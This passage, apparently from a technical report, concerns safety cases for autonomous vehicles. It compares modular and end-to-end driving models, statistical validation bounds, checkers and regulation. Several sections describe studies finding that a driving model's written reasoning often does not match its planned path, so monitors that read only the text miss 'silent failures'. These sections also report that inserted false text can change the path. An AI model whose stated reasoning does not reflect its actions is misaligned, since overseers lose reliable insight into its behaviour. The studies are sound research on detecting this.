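| Monitors | Can use the images and the network's internal data | Can also compare object lists and forecasts | Can also compare the text with the path |

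Redundant channels, an outside checker and whole-vehicle tests treat the model as a closed box, so they work for all three designs.

### When the path bypasses the object list

In the modular car, the planner gets information about the pedestrian behind the van only from the object list. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a system at General Motors (GM) whose path generator receives the detected objects and the map, but also the embeddings from which the system decoded them. After training, the path generator may rely mostly on the embeddings. The path could then lead into the pedestrian even though the list includes her, or the car could brake correctly even though the list omits her.

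The union bound shows what this does to the safety argument:

$$P(\text{unsafe path}) \le P(\text{list wrong}) + P(\text{unsafe path and list right})$$

Tests of perception put an upper bound on the first term. If the planner uses only the list, engineers can remove the second term by proving that the planner's path is safe whenever the list is correct, as they did for the controller in the taxiing aircraft. If the planner also uses embeddings, nobody can write that proof, so engineers have to measure the second term by driving. By the 3/p rule, showing that it is below one in a million hours takes three million hours of driving without such an event. Testing the paths directly would take no longer and would require no evidence about the list.

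Engineers can test whether the path depends on the list by deleting the pedestrian from it and leaving the embeddings unchanged. If the path stays the same, the list had no influence in that scene. If it changes, the list has some influence, but the path could still be unsafe in another scene where the list is correct.

A readable list is still useful to a checker, but a checker that relies on it will share any blind spot of the encoder.

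### The case for training everything together

Supporters of joint training argue that the interfaces between modules discard information. An object list might contain a pedestrian's position, speed and type, but not that she is looking at her phone. Guan and colleagues add that separate perception modules are often optimised for detection scores that have little to do with planning. In the case of the taxiing aircraft, for example, more than half of the network's inaccurate outputs still led to the right steering command. Joint training can concentrate on the errors that change the path.

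Waymo says of its own model that embeddings give the components a richer interface than objects alone, and that the training signal passes back through the whole system. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a collection of specialised modules becomes unmaintainable as a system grows, and that large models let the data determine what is relevant. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, built the company on the conviction that one large network would outperform modular, hand-coded systems, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

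The Tempe crash supports this case to some extent. A hand-written interface rule made Uber's software discard the pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. A jointly trained model has no such rule, but it could learn equally bad behavior that engineers could not find by reading the code.

Waymo nevertheless rejects what it calls pure end-to-end systems, which turn raw images directly into steering commands, because their decisions are hard to understand. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car cannot reload after an error. Waymo has an interest in this argument, since a shortcut would help newer rivals catch up. The technical gap between Waymo and Tesla is also smaller than the debate suggests. Understanding AI's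 *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that the model controlling Waymo's commercial fleet is also trained end to end. The two companies disagree mainly about what a car needs besides such a model.

### The sample-complexity argument

The best-known theoretical case for modules comes from Mobileye. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares how much data each approach needs.

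Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable probability of failure in a randomly chosen driving situation. Any random test that records only whether the whole system failed needs a number of cases proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, as with the 3/p rule. This is true even if the test only has to distinguish a system that meets the target from one that fails twice as often.

Modules allow a different calculation. Let $z_1$ be the event that the detector misses a vehicle, and $z_2$ the event that a vehicle is in a dangerous position. The car fails to respond to a dangerous vehicle with probability

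$$P(g) = P(z_2)\,P(z_1\mid z_2) \le P(z_2)\,P(z_1)$$

The inequality requires the detector to miss dangerous vehicles no more often than other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider this reasonable because dangerous vehicles are close and so easier to detect, and because unusual vehicles appear more often at the roadside than directly ahead.

They then extend the argument to $T$ events that must all occur before the car fails, such as misses by several detectors. If earlier events raise the probability of each later one by at most a factor of $c$, then

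$$P(g) \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

This bound shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Suppose three detectors each miss nothing in the same million test cases. By the paper's formula, all three miss rates are below $1.6\times10^{-5}$ with 95% confidence. With $c=1.1$, the probability that all three miss is below $6\times10^{-15}$. Testing only the combined system on the same million cases would give a bound of $3\times10^{-6}$.

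Almost all of this improvement comes from the assumption about $c$. In the earlier comparison of camera and lidar detectors, the lowest correlation between misses was 0.16. If each further detector missed 16% of the cases the previous ones missed, the bound would be about $4\times10^{-7}$, only seven times better than the direct test. The assumption about dangerous vehicles can also fail. Many dangerous pedestrians are dangerous because a van hid them until the last moment, which also makes them hard to detect.

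To cover the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the failure probabilities of all its parts, double the sum, and add the probability that the car fails although every part worked. They assume this last probability is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. Failures like Waymo's school bus problem, in which two parts no longer matched, would also belong here unless engineers had defined the mismatch as a failure of one part.

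### What the argument leaves open

The paper shows that validating a closed box takes about $1/\varepsilon$ cases and predicts that training takes far more, but it does not prove that end-to-end training needs more data than modular training. Today's driving models often start from networks already trained on large collections of images and text. Waymo, for example, trained part of its model using Google's Gemini. A model that starts this way may need far fewer driving examples than one trained from scratch, a case the 2016 analysis does not cover.

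The minimum amount of validation applies to pretrained models too, because it depends only on the failure rate. Developers can avoid this minimum by choosing dangerous cases to simulate and correcting for how rarely they occur on the road. But the result then depends on how realistic the simulator is and how well the developers know how often those cases occur.

The comparison is also uneven because the bound for modules requires an assumption about dependence and the limit for closed boxes does not. Under the same assumption, a developer could run two end-to-end models as redundant channels and multiply their failure rates. But a jointly trained model with readable outputs does not automatically get the modular bound. The multiplication in that bound requires that the car can fail only if the detector fails, and a path generator that also takes embeddings as input can fail when detection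 is correct.

### Compound AI

GM and Mobileye both use the name "compound AI" for designs between modular and end-to-end driving, but their designs differ. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and actuation layers that engineers develop and refine independently. Written rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety cover principles that the system does not have to learn. Contracts between modules would still make sense in Mobileye's design.

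GM keeps a shared encoder and trains the system end to end. It adds decoders that output tracks and maps, and guardrails that check each path against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal argues that these outputs make it easier for engineers to test components and trace faults. That is plausible for faults in the decoders, but the path generator accesses the embeddings directly, which limits what such tests can show about the car's driving.

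Both companies have a commercial interest in the approach. Mobileye presents it as the basis of its driver-assistance and driverless systems and of its own chip, and GM plans to derive all of its driving products from one such system. Neither publication gives failure rates or a comparison with other designs. Agarwal presents GM's version as a solution for 99% of everyday driving and leaves rare situations to further research, but meeting a target of one crash in a million hours depends largely on the remaining 1%.

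### Does the written reasoning describe the scene?

Written reasoning seems able to replace the missing object list, since engineers can compare each sentence with the scene and the path. NVIDIA built Alpamayo's training data for this purpose. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that each training text is tied to one driving decision and mentions only the factors that motivated it.

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips. They used keyword searches to compare the 300 resulting reasoning texts with automatically generated labels of nearby objects and with the planned paths. Overall fidelity was 42.5%, the average of 35.3% for naming the right objects and 49.6% for naming an action that matched the planned path. When the text described a stop, the path kept going in 37.9% of cases.

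The object score is the number of correctly named objects divided by the number of objects that were either named or relevant. Suppose the text is "slow down for the vehicle ahead", and the labels contain that vehicle, a car in the next lane and a pedestrian. The text scores one third, although it may be a good explanation. Alpamayo is trained to leave out objects that did not motivate the decision.

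This also affects the most alarming result, 94 "missed pedestrians". Mayumu and colleagues counted pedestrians as relevant if they were within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side, which includes people on the pavement. The 94 are a third of the 282 outputs with labelled obstacles, so they probably include repeated runs of the same clips. The model may have detected some of these people but left them out of its output. The test for stopping may also be too strict, because a car correctly described as stopping at a distant traffic light can still be moving when its planned path ends.

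Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of the area. In 38 of 265 cases (14.3%), the path changed while the text stayed the same. They call these silent failures, since a monitor that reads only the text would miss them. However, Alpamayo generates each path from random noise, so some of the paths might have changed even without the blur. Changing the random seed alone changed the text in 88 of the 100 clips.

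The study is therefore weak evidence about how often Alpamayo misses pedestrians, but it shows that the model's text is not a reliable substitute for an object list. A safety argument requires evidence of which objects the system missed, and text that omits objects by design cannot provide it.

### Does the path follow the reasoning?

Even an accurate text may not influence the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo's path generator reads the stored data for the whole input, including the images and recent motion, as well as the text. It can therefore generate a path without using the text, just as GM's path generator can do so without using the object list.

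Experimenters can test this by replacing the text and leaving everything else unchanged. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did so with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They compared each edit's effect with that of a harmless paraphrase, and expressed the effect as a percentage of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, edits that changed the decision had an effect of 14% to 19%. For AutoVLA and ORION, these edits had an average effect of only 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of 16%.

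AutoVLA's results show why agreement between text and path is weak evidence. On one data set, its path went to the side that the text announced in 187 of 202 cases, yet changing what the text said barely moved the path. The same image data probably determined both. Alpamayo-1.5 went to the announced side in only 71 of 155 cases, although its path responded more to edits. The measurement may partly explain that low figure, because it used the side on which the path ended, and a car that moves slightly to the right on a left-hand bend still ends up on the left.

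Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that ORION's predicted path depended on the text but not on its meaning. When they inserted a text that had accompanied braking, the predicted distance after three seconds shrank by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the reduction.

With Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, a false report of a car ahead on an empty simulated road left the vehicle 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. The simulator looked unlike the model's training data, and Nguyen and colleagues regard the size of this effect as an upper limit. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two models with contradictory instructions, such as emergency braking and aggressive acceleration. Their paths were nearly identical whenever the models had images or the car's recent motion.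 Text seems to matter more when the images are unfamiliar or contain little information.

A stronger link between text and path makes the text better evidence, but it is not always safer, because errors in the text can then affect the driving. On an empty suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and got stuck in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, the model completed the route every time.

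Developers are trying to strengthen the link between text and path in training and to check it on the road. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes the training texts from the internal records of a rule-based planner, so that each text describes what determined the path. The trained network could still learn to produce text and path separately. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that test during a drive whether Alpamayo's text and path agree. Such a monitor can detect a contradiction between the two, but it can't detect an error they share, such as when neither accounts for a pedestrian.

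### Testing and checking the closed box

Joint training makes old test results harder to reuse, because retraining a shared encoder can change perception, prediction and planning at once. Waymo trains smaller models to imitate its large ones, which cannot run fast enough in a car, so the safety evidence has to come from the smaller model that does the driving.

Simulation can provide more miles, but it may share the driving model's weaknesses. Waymo's driving software, its simulator and the "critic" that evaluates its driving all derive from one foundation model. If that model represents some kind of road user badly, the simulator may rarely generate such road users and the critic may fail to detect bad driving around them. Waymo's use of recorded driving and human experts reduces this risk, but a safety case would still need evidence that the critic detects errors the driving model cannot.

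An outside checker avoids some of these difficulties. Waymo has a separate validation layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer also uses AI, so it is probably too complex to verify completely. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its perception may depend on the driving model. In its 2025 account, Waymo lists validation on the road as one use of the objects its driving model outputs, and the same model generates signals for that validation.

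### Two stacks in one car

NVIDIA combines an end-to-end system with a complete modular one. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end stack handles the core driving while a classical safety stack runs in parallel. On its DRIVE AV platform, NVIDIA deploys Alpamayo on the end-to-end stack and pairs it with safety-certified perception and planning. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's, according to NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq.

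A safety case would need a more exact rule for choosing a path. If the car adds safety and comfort into one score, it can choose a more dangerous path because that path is more comfortable. The induction argument for checkers applies if the classical stack first rejects every path that fails a safety test and considers comfort only among the rest.

The rule also has to specify which object list it uses. Suppose only the end-to-end model responds to the pedestrian behind the van. If the rule uses the classical stack's list, the model's hard stop looks unnecessary, and the car might choose the classical stack's path, which leads into her. Testing each path against both stacks' views of the scene, as the Safety Shell does, would avoid this, but Alpamayo would have to output a view that the other stack could read.

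Here too, a common cause could make both stacks fail. RoboHorizon reports that the whole system runs on a single chip and has no lidar. A hardware fault could therefore stop both stacks, and glare could blind the cameras that both use.

### Limits on operating conditions

Developers can also restrict a model to the conditions in which it performs well. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) argue that these limits should describe when a model starts to fail and how badly it fails. Both researchers work at NVIDIA, which makes the model they tested.

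Alpamayo-R1 ran on 1,996 recorded clips, once with clean images and once with each of eight disturbances: four levels of noise, darkening, brightening and two levels of fog. For each type of scene, the noise limit was the highest tested level at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its clean value. For all scenes combined, the limit was 50.

The study measured severity by comparing the paths from clean and disturbed images in the 5,443 cases where the written reasoning changed. A statistical model divided the differences into six bands, and the study classes the top two as severe. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of all disturbed runs in which the reasoning changed and the path difference was severe.

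| Scene | Noise limit | Reasoning changed | Severe, if reasoning changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 50 | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 40% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 70 | 36% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 70 | 28% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signal | 70 | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 70 | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The model tolerates the most noise at stop signals and intersections, but these also have the highest shares of severe changes. A single noise limit would hide this. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights remain visible in heavy noise, but that wrongly choosing to stop or go changes the path a lot.

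The noise limits are uncertain. When the clips were resampled, the limit for stop signals came out at 70 in only 56% of samples, and the plausible range for lane keeping was 10 to 70. The percentage rule also favours scenes with larger clean errors, allowing an extra 37 centimetres at stop signals but only 20 in lane keeping.

"Severe" describes the distance between two paths, not a crash. The data set does not show which changes would have caused a collision, and the recorded scenes could not react to the car. The results also come from one model and one data set. They are useful for deciding which conditions to test further, but they do not provide a crash rate for any condition.

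Changes in the reasoning text could also serve as a warning. When the text changed, the paths differed about five times as much on average as when it stayed the same. The amount of text that changed made no difference. But a car in fog has no clean image for comparison, so it cannot apply this test directly.

Wayve has worked with the University of Warwick on a related method. The university's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) presents a framework for testing data sets against the operational design domain. It can show, for example, that a data set contains too little fog, but not whether the model drives safely in fog.

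### A safety case for spoken instructions

Models that understand language bring a new hazard, because a passenger can tell the car to do something dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable argument templates for this problem. Its RAISE method extends a standard hazard and risk analysis with the expected results of safe instructions.

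Engineers use one template to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. They divide each claim by driving situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing, and attach evidence to the most detailed claims. For reversing, they would have to show that the car refuses the instruction when somebody is behind it and obeys when the way is clear.

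Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, in the CARLA simulator. The result organises the claims clearly, but it does not set acceptable failure rates or show how to calculate the vehicle's failure rate. One function in the hazard analysis is processing camera information properly, which is as hard to prove as any other claim about perception. The experiments on written reasoning also suggest that engineers have to test what the car does, because the model's path may not match a written refusal to reverse.

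### What a replacement for contracts would need

For an end-to-end model, engineers would like to show that

$$P(\text{the car leaves the safe states within an hour}) \le \varepsilon$$

throughout the operational design domain, in a closed loop, with far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ hours of driving. In the modular car, contracts helped because they provided an intermediate property $Q$, such as "every pedestrian within braking distance is on the object list within 0.3 seconds". A replacement for contracts would need a $Q$ that meets three conditions:

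1. Engineers can tell from labelled data whether $Q$ holds.
2. They can prove that the path is safe whenever $Q$ holds.
3. A violation of $Q$ causes harm only together with other events, and engineers can measure these events separately and limit how strongly they depend on each other.

Existing results meet only some of these conditions. Proofs about networks could establish the second, but existing methods work only for small networks. The 2016 bound uses the third condition but assumes the limit on dependence instead of deriving it. Conformal prediction needs no $Q$ and works for any model, but it still requires about $1/\varepsilon$ drives, where $\varepsilon$ is now the failure rate per drive.

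Tests that edit the written reasoning check whether the text could serve as $Q$ by measuring how far the path moves on average. A proof would need the probability of an unsafe path when the text is correct, which even a large average effect does not establish.

A checker comes closest. Its $Q$ is that its own perception has reported every relevant obstacle in time. Both $Q$ and the fallback need separate evidence. The argument also doesn't rely on the end-to-end model driving well. To count the model's good driving as a second layer of protection, engineers would have to show that the model rarely fails in the same situations as the checker, which requires the same evidence of independence that redundant channels need.

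Developers could also restore the interface by training the modules together but allowing the path generator to read only the object list. The contract for the planner would then apply again, but the planner would lose the additional information that makes embeddings attractive. Joint training might also lead the modules to encode extra information in the list, for example by slightly shifting a pedestrian's reported position to indicate her intentions. The entries would still look readable but would no longer mean exactly what the contract specifies, and the encoding could change each time the developers retrain the system.

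## Writing the safety case and judging it

Contracts, error rates, monitors and checkers each support part of the claim that a car is safe. A developer has to combine them into one argument that someone outside the project can follow and challenge. The argument for the scene with the parked van is short enough to write out almost in full.

### A safety case for one scene

Suppose the top claim is that, in dry daylight and at up to 30 km/h, the car hits a pedestrian who comes into view at least 10 metres ahead less than once in a million hours. Five claims with illustrative numbers support it.

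| Claim | Evidence | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out like this at most once in 100 hours | Counts from recorded drives | The recorded streets and times match those the car will serve |
| Perception lists her late (after more than 0.3 seconds) or loses her in at most 1 scene in 20,000 | Labelled scenes | Daylight and clean lenses |
| If perception lists her in time, prediction fails to forecast a path into the lane in at most 1 scene in 100,000 | Replays of perception's real output | Objects keep their history when their class changes |
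| If the forecast is right, planning and brakes respond too late or too weakly in at most 1 scene in 100,000 | Simulation and brake tests | Dry road and sound tyres |
| Crashes of this kind while one of these assumptions is false happen at most once in 5 million hours | Monitor tests and weather records | The monitors still work in the conditions they have to detect |

If every crash in this scene involves a module failure or a false assumption, the crash rate per hour is at most

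$$0.01\times\left(5\times10^{-5}+10^{-5}+10^{-5}\right)+2\times10^{-7}=9\times10^{-7}$$

This sum does not require the failures to be independent, but it depends on two statements that belong to no single module. Together, they make up the claim that the modules combine safely. The first, about timing, is that the car stops with 90 centimetres to spare, as calculated earlier. Arithmetic and a few runs on a test track can support this.

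The other statement, that the list of failures is complete, is much harder to support. A table like this one would have had a row for Waymo's school bus problem only if somebody had written down what the old planning feature needed. Evidence for completeness has to come from a hazard analysis and tests of the whole car.

If each of the five numbers has a confidence of 99%, the total holds with a confidence of at least 95%. Reaching 99% for perception takes about 92,000 scenes without a late report. A fleet that meets one such scene every 100 hours would need 9.2 million hours to collect them, so most would have to be staged or simulated. The developer must then also claim that these scenes are as hard for perception as real ones.

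The top claim also does not cover a pedestrian who appears 8 metres ahead. The car would hit her at about 14 km/h even if every module met its contract. Such crashes count towards the vehicle-level target, so the full safety case needs another claim to cover them, probably about how slowly the car passes parked vans.

### From a crash limit to a miss rate

For real traffic, somebody has to work out which perception errors belong in the second row. Salay and colleagues designed their 2021 template for this step. It uses its pairs of traffic situations $S_i$ and dangerous error patterns $M_i$ to split up the probability of a crash caused by perception:

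$$P(\text{crash})\le r+\sum_i P(\text{crash}\mid S_i,M_i)\;P(M_i\mid S_i)\;P(S_i)$$

The term $r$ covers crashes that fit none of the listed pairs. Only the middle factor, the chance of the error pattern in that situation, depends directly on the perception module.

In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using the lidar detector PointPillars at ten images a second.

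1. They assume a stopped vehicle at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart. The car travels 1.11 metres per image, so $P(S)$ is 0.0022.
2. Physics and simulation show that an interruption of 0.48 seconds in braking can cause a crash. That is five images. The tracking software keeps an object through nine missed images, so the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times in an approach of up to 55 images.
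3. In test images with a car ahead, the detector missed it in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%.
4. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 images is 0.00115% in ordinary scenes and 0.206% in crowded ones. Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, $P(M\mid S)$ is about 0.0001.
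5. They assume that every such pattern ends in a crash. The product is $2.2\times10^{-7}$.

The result covers one situation and does not determine $r$. To estimate $r$, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of situations that precede crashes, which accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles. The missing 0.6% is a share of crashes, so it must be multiplied by a crash rate before it is added to the sum. The figure also describes human drivers, and an automated car can crash in ways that people seldom do, which the list would not contain.

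### Guidance for the rest of the argument

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, covers the levels above and around this link. It provides argument patterns that a developer fills in. The top level has one branch for driving inside the defined operating context and another for leaving it, whether by a planned handover to a human or by accident. In the van example, the second branch would have to deal with the first minute of rain.

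Below that, the argument repeats at each level of the design, from the vehicle to its subsystems. Each safety requirement must have evidence at its own level, a design that addresses it at the next level down, or both. Every level also needs a claim that its hazardous failures are under control, and the underlying process includes a search for common-cause failures throughout.

SACE also marks points where the basis for a claim needs its own argument. A list of hazards, for example, needs evidence that it is sufficient. Many of the patterns deal with this kind of confidence, which Hawkins and colleagues consider especially important for autonomous systems. The van example would need separate arguments that the failure list is complete and that the staged scenes resemble real ones.

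The July 2026 version mainly revises the part on verification. SACE goes only as far as the requirements for subsystems, and a companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), deals with learned components. SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and covers only work done before the car enters service.

Two standards fill some of these gaps. UL 4600, the US standard for evaluating autonomous products, lists topics that a safety case must address and requires independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds in service. For the van scene, one indicator could be the share of pedestrians that perception listed late.

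ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It covers how to derive these components' safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage training and test data, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. A developer following it would have to justify the choice of test scenes, including by showing that they contain enough children and wheelchair users. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives a formula for combining the modules' error rates.

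### What the UN rules ask for

Regulators now want to see safety cases. On 24 June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted two instruments that *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes as the first global framework for automated driving systems. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template, and each participating country decides whether and how to put it into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 sets out how authorities approve vehicles before sale, and it is not yet in force. According to a notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

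Both instruments require a documented safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews it. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January draft of the global regulation requires the safety case to demonstrate that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The draft also requires the manufacturer to describe the operational design domain, show that its simulations are credible, run an audited safety management system and report incidents after launch.

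The draft sets no numerical performance limits and does not require any particular technology. In the van example, the manufacturer would therefore choose the "once in a million hours" figure itself and have to defend it to the assessor.

These accounts do not describe any duty to provide separate evidence for perception, prediction and planning. The requirements they list apply to the whole driving system, which must, for example, detect and respond to relevant objects. A general duty to test modules would also fit badly with rules that do not mandate a particular technology, because a system built as a single network has no modules to test.

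Claims about individual modules still matter if a manufacturer makes them. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises draft guidance that lets assessors use the claims in the safety case to choose their own test scenarios. The draft also requires a root-cause analysis of any collision during the approval tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show how it dealt with the causes. This is easier if the car recorded, for example, whether a pedestrian was on its object list.

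Japan raised the same difficulty in October 2026. In its proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raises concerns that end-to-end systems' decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the root causes of problems are hard to identify. It also asks whether these systems need separate requirements. The UN working party could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

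### Injecting errors into the whole car

A developer can test the claim about combination by simulating the whole car and deliberately corrupting one module's output. In the van scene, the simulator removes the pedestrian from the object list for the first 0.1 seconds in one run, 0.2 seconds in the next, and so on, while everything else runs normally. If the car is travelling at 30 km/h and the pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, the earlier formula gives perception a time limit of 0.4 seconds, so crashes should begin at delays just above that.

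If they already begin at 0.2 seconds, the argument is missing something. For instance, the tracking software might wait for two more images before it passes a new object to the planner. Each module could be working as designed without any contract covering this delay.

Salay and colleagues suggest two uses of simulation. The first is to inject random examples of a dangerous error pattern and measure how often they end in a crash, which replaces the cautious assumption that they always do. The second is to simulate the situation many times and check whether every run that ends in a crash contains one of the listed patterns. By the 3/p rule, 300 crashes that all fit the list would show that fewer than 1% have some other cause. This check can reveal causes missing from the list, but only those the simulator can reproduce.

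### Checking contracts in simulation

In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote contracts for perception, control and the surrounding traffic, and used a model checker to prove that together these prevent the car from running into a vehicle ahead. They then monitored every contract while InterFuser, a published AI driving system, drove a simulated car in CARLA on a three-lane highway with two other cars manoeuvring around it.

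The car crashed in 62 of 288 runs. The simulator records the true positions of all vehicles, so the team could determine which contracts had failed at any moment. The last column of the table counts failures in the dangerous moments that led directly to a crash.

| Contract | Runs with a violation | Violated just before a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Perception places the other cars in the right lane, with a distance error of at most 2 m | 169 | 58 |
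| Control brakes when the estimated gap is too short | 127 | 52 |
| The car as a whole brakes when the true gap is too short | 151 | 57 |
| Other cars do not suddenly leave the car too little room to brake | 146 | 0 |

At least 107 runs violated the perception contract without crashing, so a count of violations is a poor estimate of the crash rate. In 51 of the crashes, both perception and control had broken their contracts, which makes it hard to attribute those crashes to one of them. Within control, the planning part had failed before 50 crashes and the braking decision before 45. In some cases, the system detected the danger but did not brake.

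Three crashes happened even though the car had violated none of its own contracts, which should have been impossible if the proof was correct. Another car had hit the test car from behind while changing lanes and dragged it along, and the software counted this as a frontal collision. The fault was in the definition of a crash, and testing only the modules would not have revealed it.

The most important result for a safety case is that, by the team's own formula, braking during the dangerous run-up could have prevented only one of the 62 crashes. The broken module contracts in the other run-ups may therefore have made little difference. The run-up begins only once the gap is dangerous, so the zero in the last row doesn't count a car that breaks its contract just before that by cutting in too closely. It therefore doesn't establish that the assumptions about traffic were correct, as Goyal and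 colleagues conclude it does.

Another possible reason is that InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres. At the braking rate the team assumed, 4.6 metres per second squared, a car travelling faster than 49 km/h needs more than 20 metres to stop. The contracts used in the proof have no such limit on range. The team added it when adapting them to the simulator, so the contracts they monitored were weaker than the ones they had proved sufficient. The assumed braking rate, which they describe as "eyeballed" from the literature, is also low for an emergency stop, and harder braking might have prevented more of the crashes.

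### What road data can confirm

Driving on real roads tests the top claim directly. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance is more than enough to measure injury crashes, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

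This record is strong evidence that the whole system performed well where and when it drove, but it does not confirm the reasons a combined safety case gives for that performance. The safety case could be wrong about how often perception fails, and the car could still reach the same record if planning made up for the failures. The next change to planning might then remove that protection. The record also covers many software releases, and it is only about as long as the minimum Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths.

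An average can also hide poor performance in one part of the operational design domain. Suppose 95% of the miles are on city streets, where the crash rate is 85% below the human rate, and 5% are on freeways, where it is only 25% below. If human drivers crash equally often on both, the overall reduction is 82%. These shares are invented, but they show why each part of the domain needs its own result.

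Fortune also reports that several Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway, and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so these events would not appear in a count of injury crashes.

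These events count against a safety case that claims the car recognises a closed road. The cause could lie in perception, in the map or in the planner's rules, and the events alone do not show which. It also matters that several cars made the mistake, because cars with the same software are likely to fail in the same place for the same reason. A thousand cars passing one construction zone are therefore not a thousand independent tests.

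Developers can also use road data to test individual numbers in the argument. In the van example, the predicted rate is at most $9\times10^{-7}$ crashes an hour. If that prediction were right, two such crashes in 100,000 hours would have a probability of about 0.4%, so they would be good evidence that it is wrong. Waiting for crashes puts people at risk, and the safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are meant to give an earlier warning.

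GlobalAutoRegs summarises research on such indicators that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The research used recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a crash looked more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is useful for spotting a trend across a fleet, but too imprecise to show that a crash rate is below one per million hours. ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, which would set out good practice for judging safety from road data, is still a working draft.

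### Reviewing the case

A reviewer can begin by asking who is responsible for each assumption. Every assumption needs another module that guarantees it, a monitor that detects when it fails, or a rule that keeps the car out of conditions where it is false. An assumption with none of these is a defect. In the CARLA study, the whole-car contract depended on perception reaching as far as the braking distance, but no contract required this. In the van example, the team that decides when the fleet operates might be responsible for the "dry road" assumption. The reviewer should then ask what a vehicle does when rain starts mid-trip.

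The next things to check are the units and the confidence, because errors in them can be huge and are quick to find. The result of the stopped-vehicle example, $2.2\times10^{-7}$, is a probability per image. At 36,000 images an hour, it allows one crash in about 125 hours. Misreading it as a probability per hour would give one crash in 4.5 million hours. A good test is to imagine the sensor running twice as fast. If the number halves although the car is no safer, it is a rate per image.

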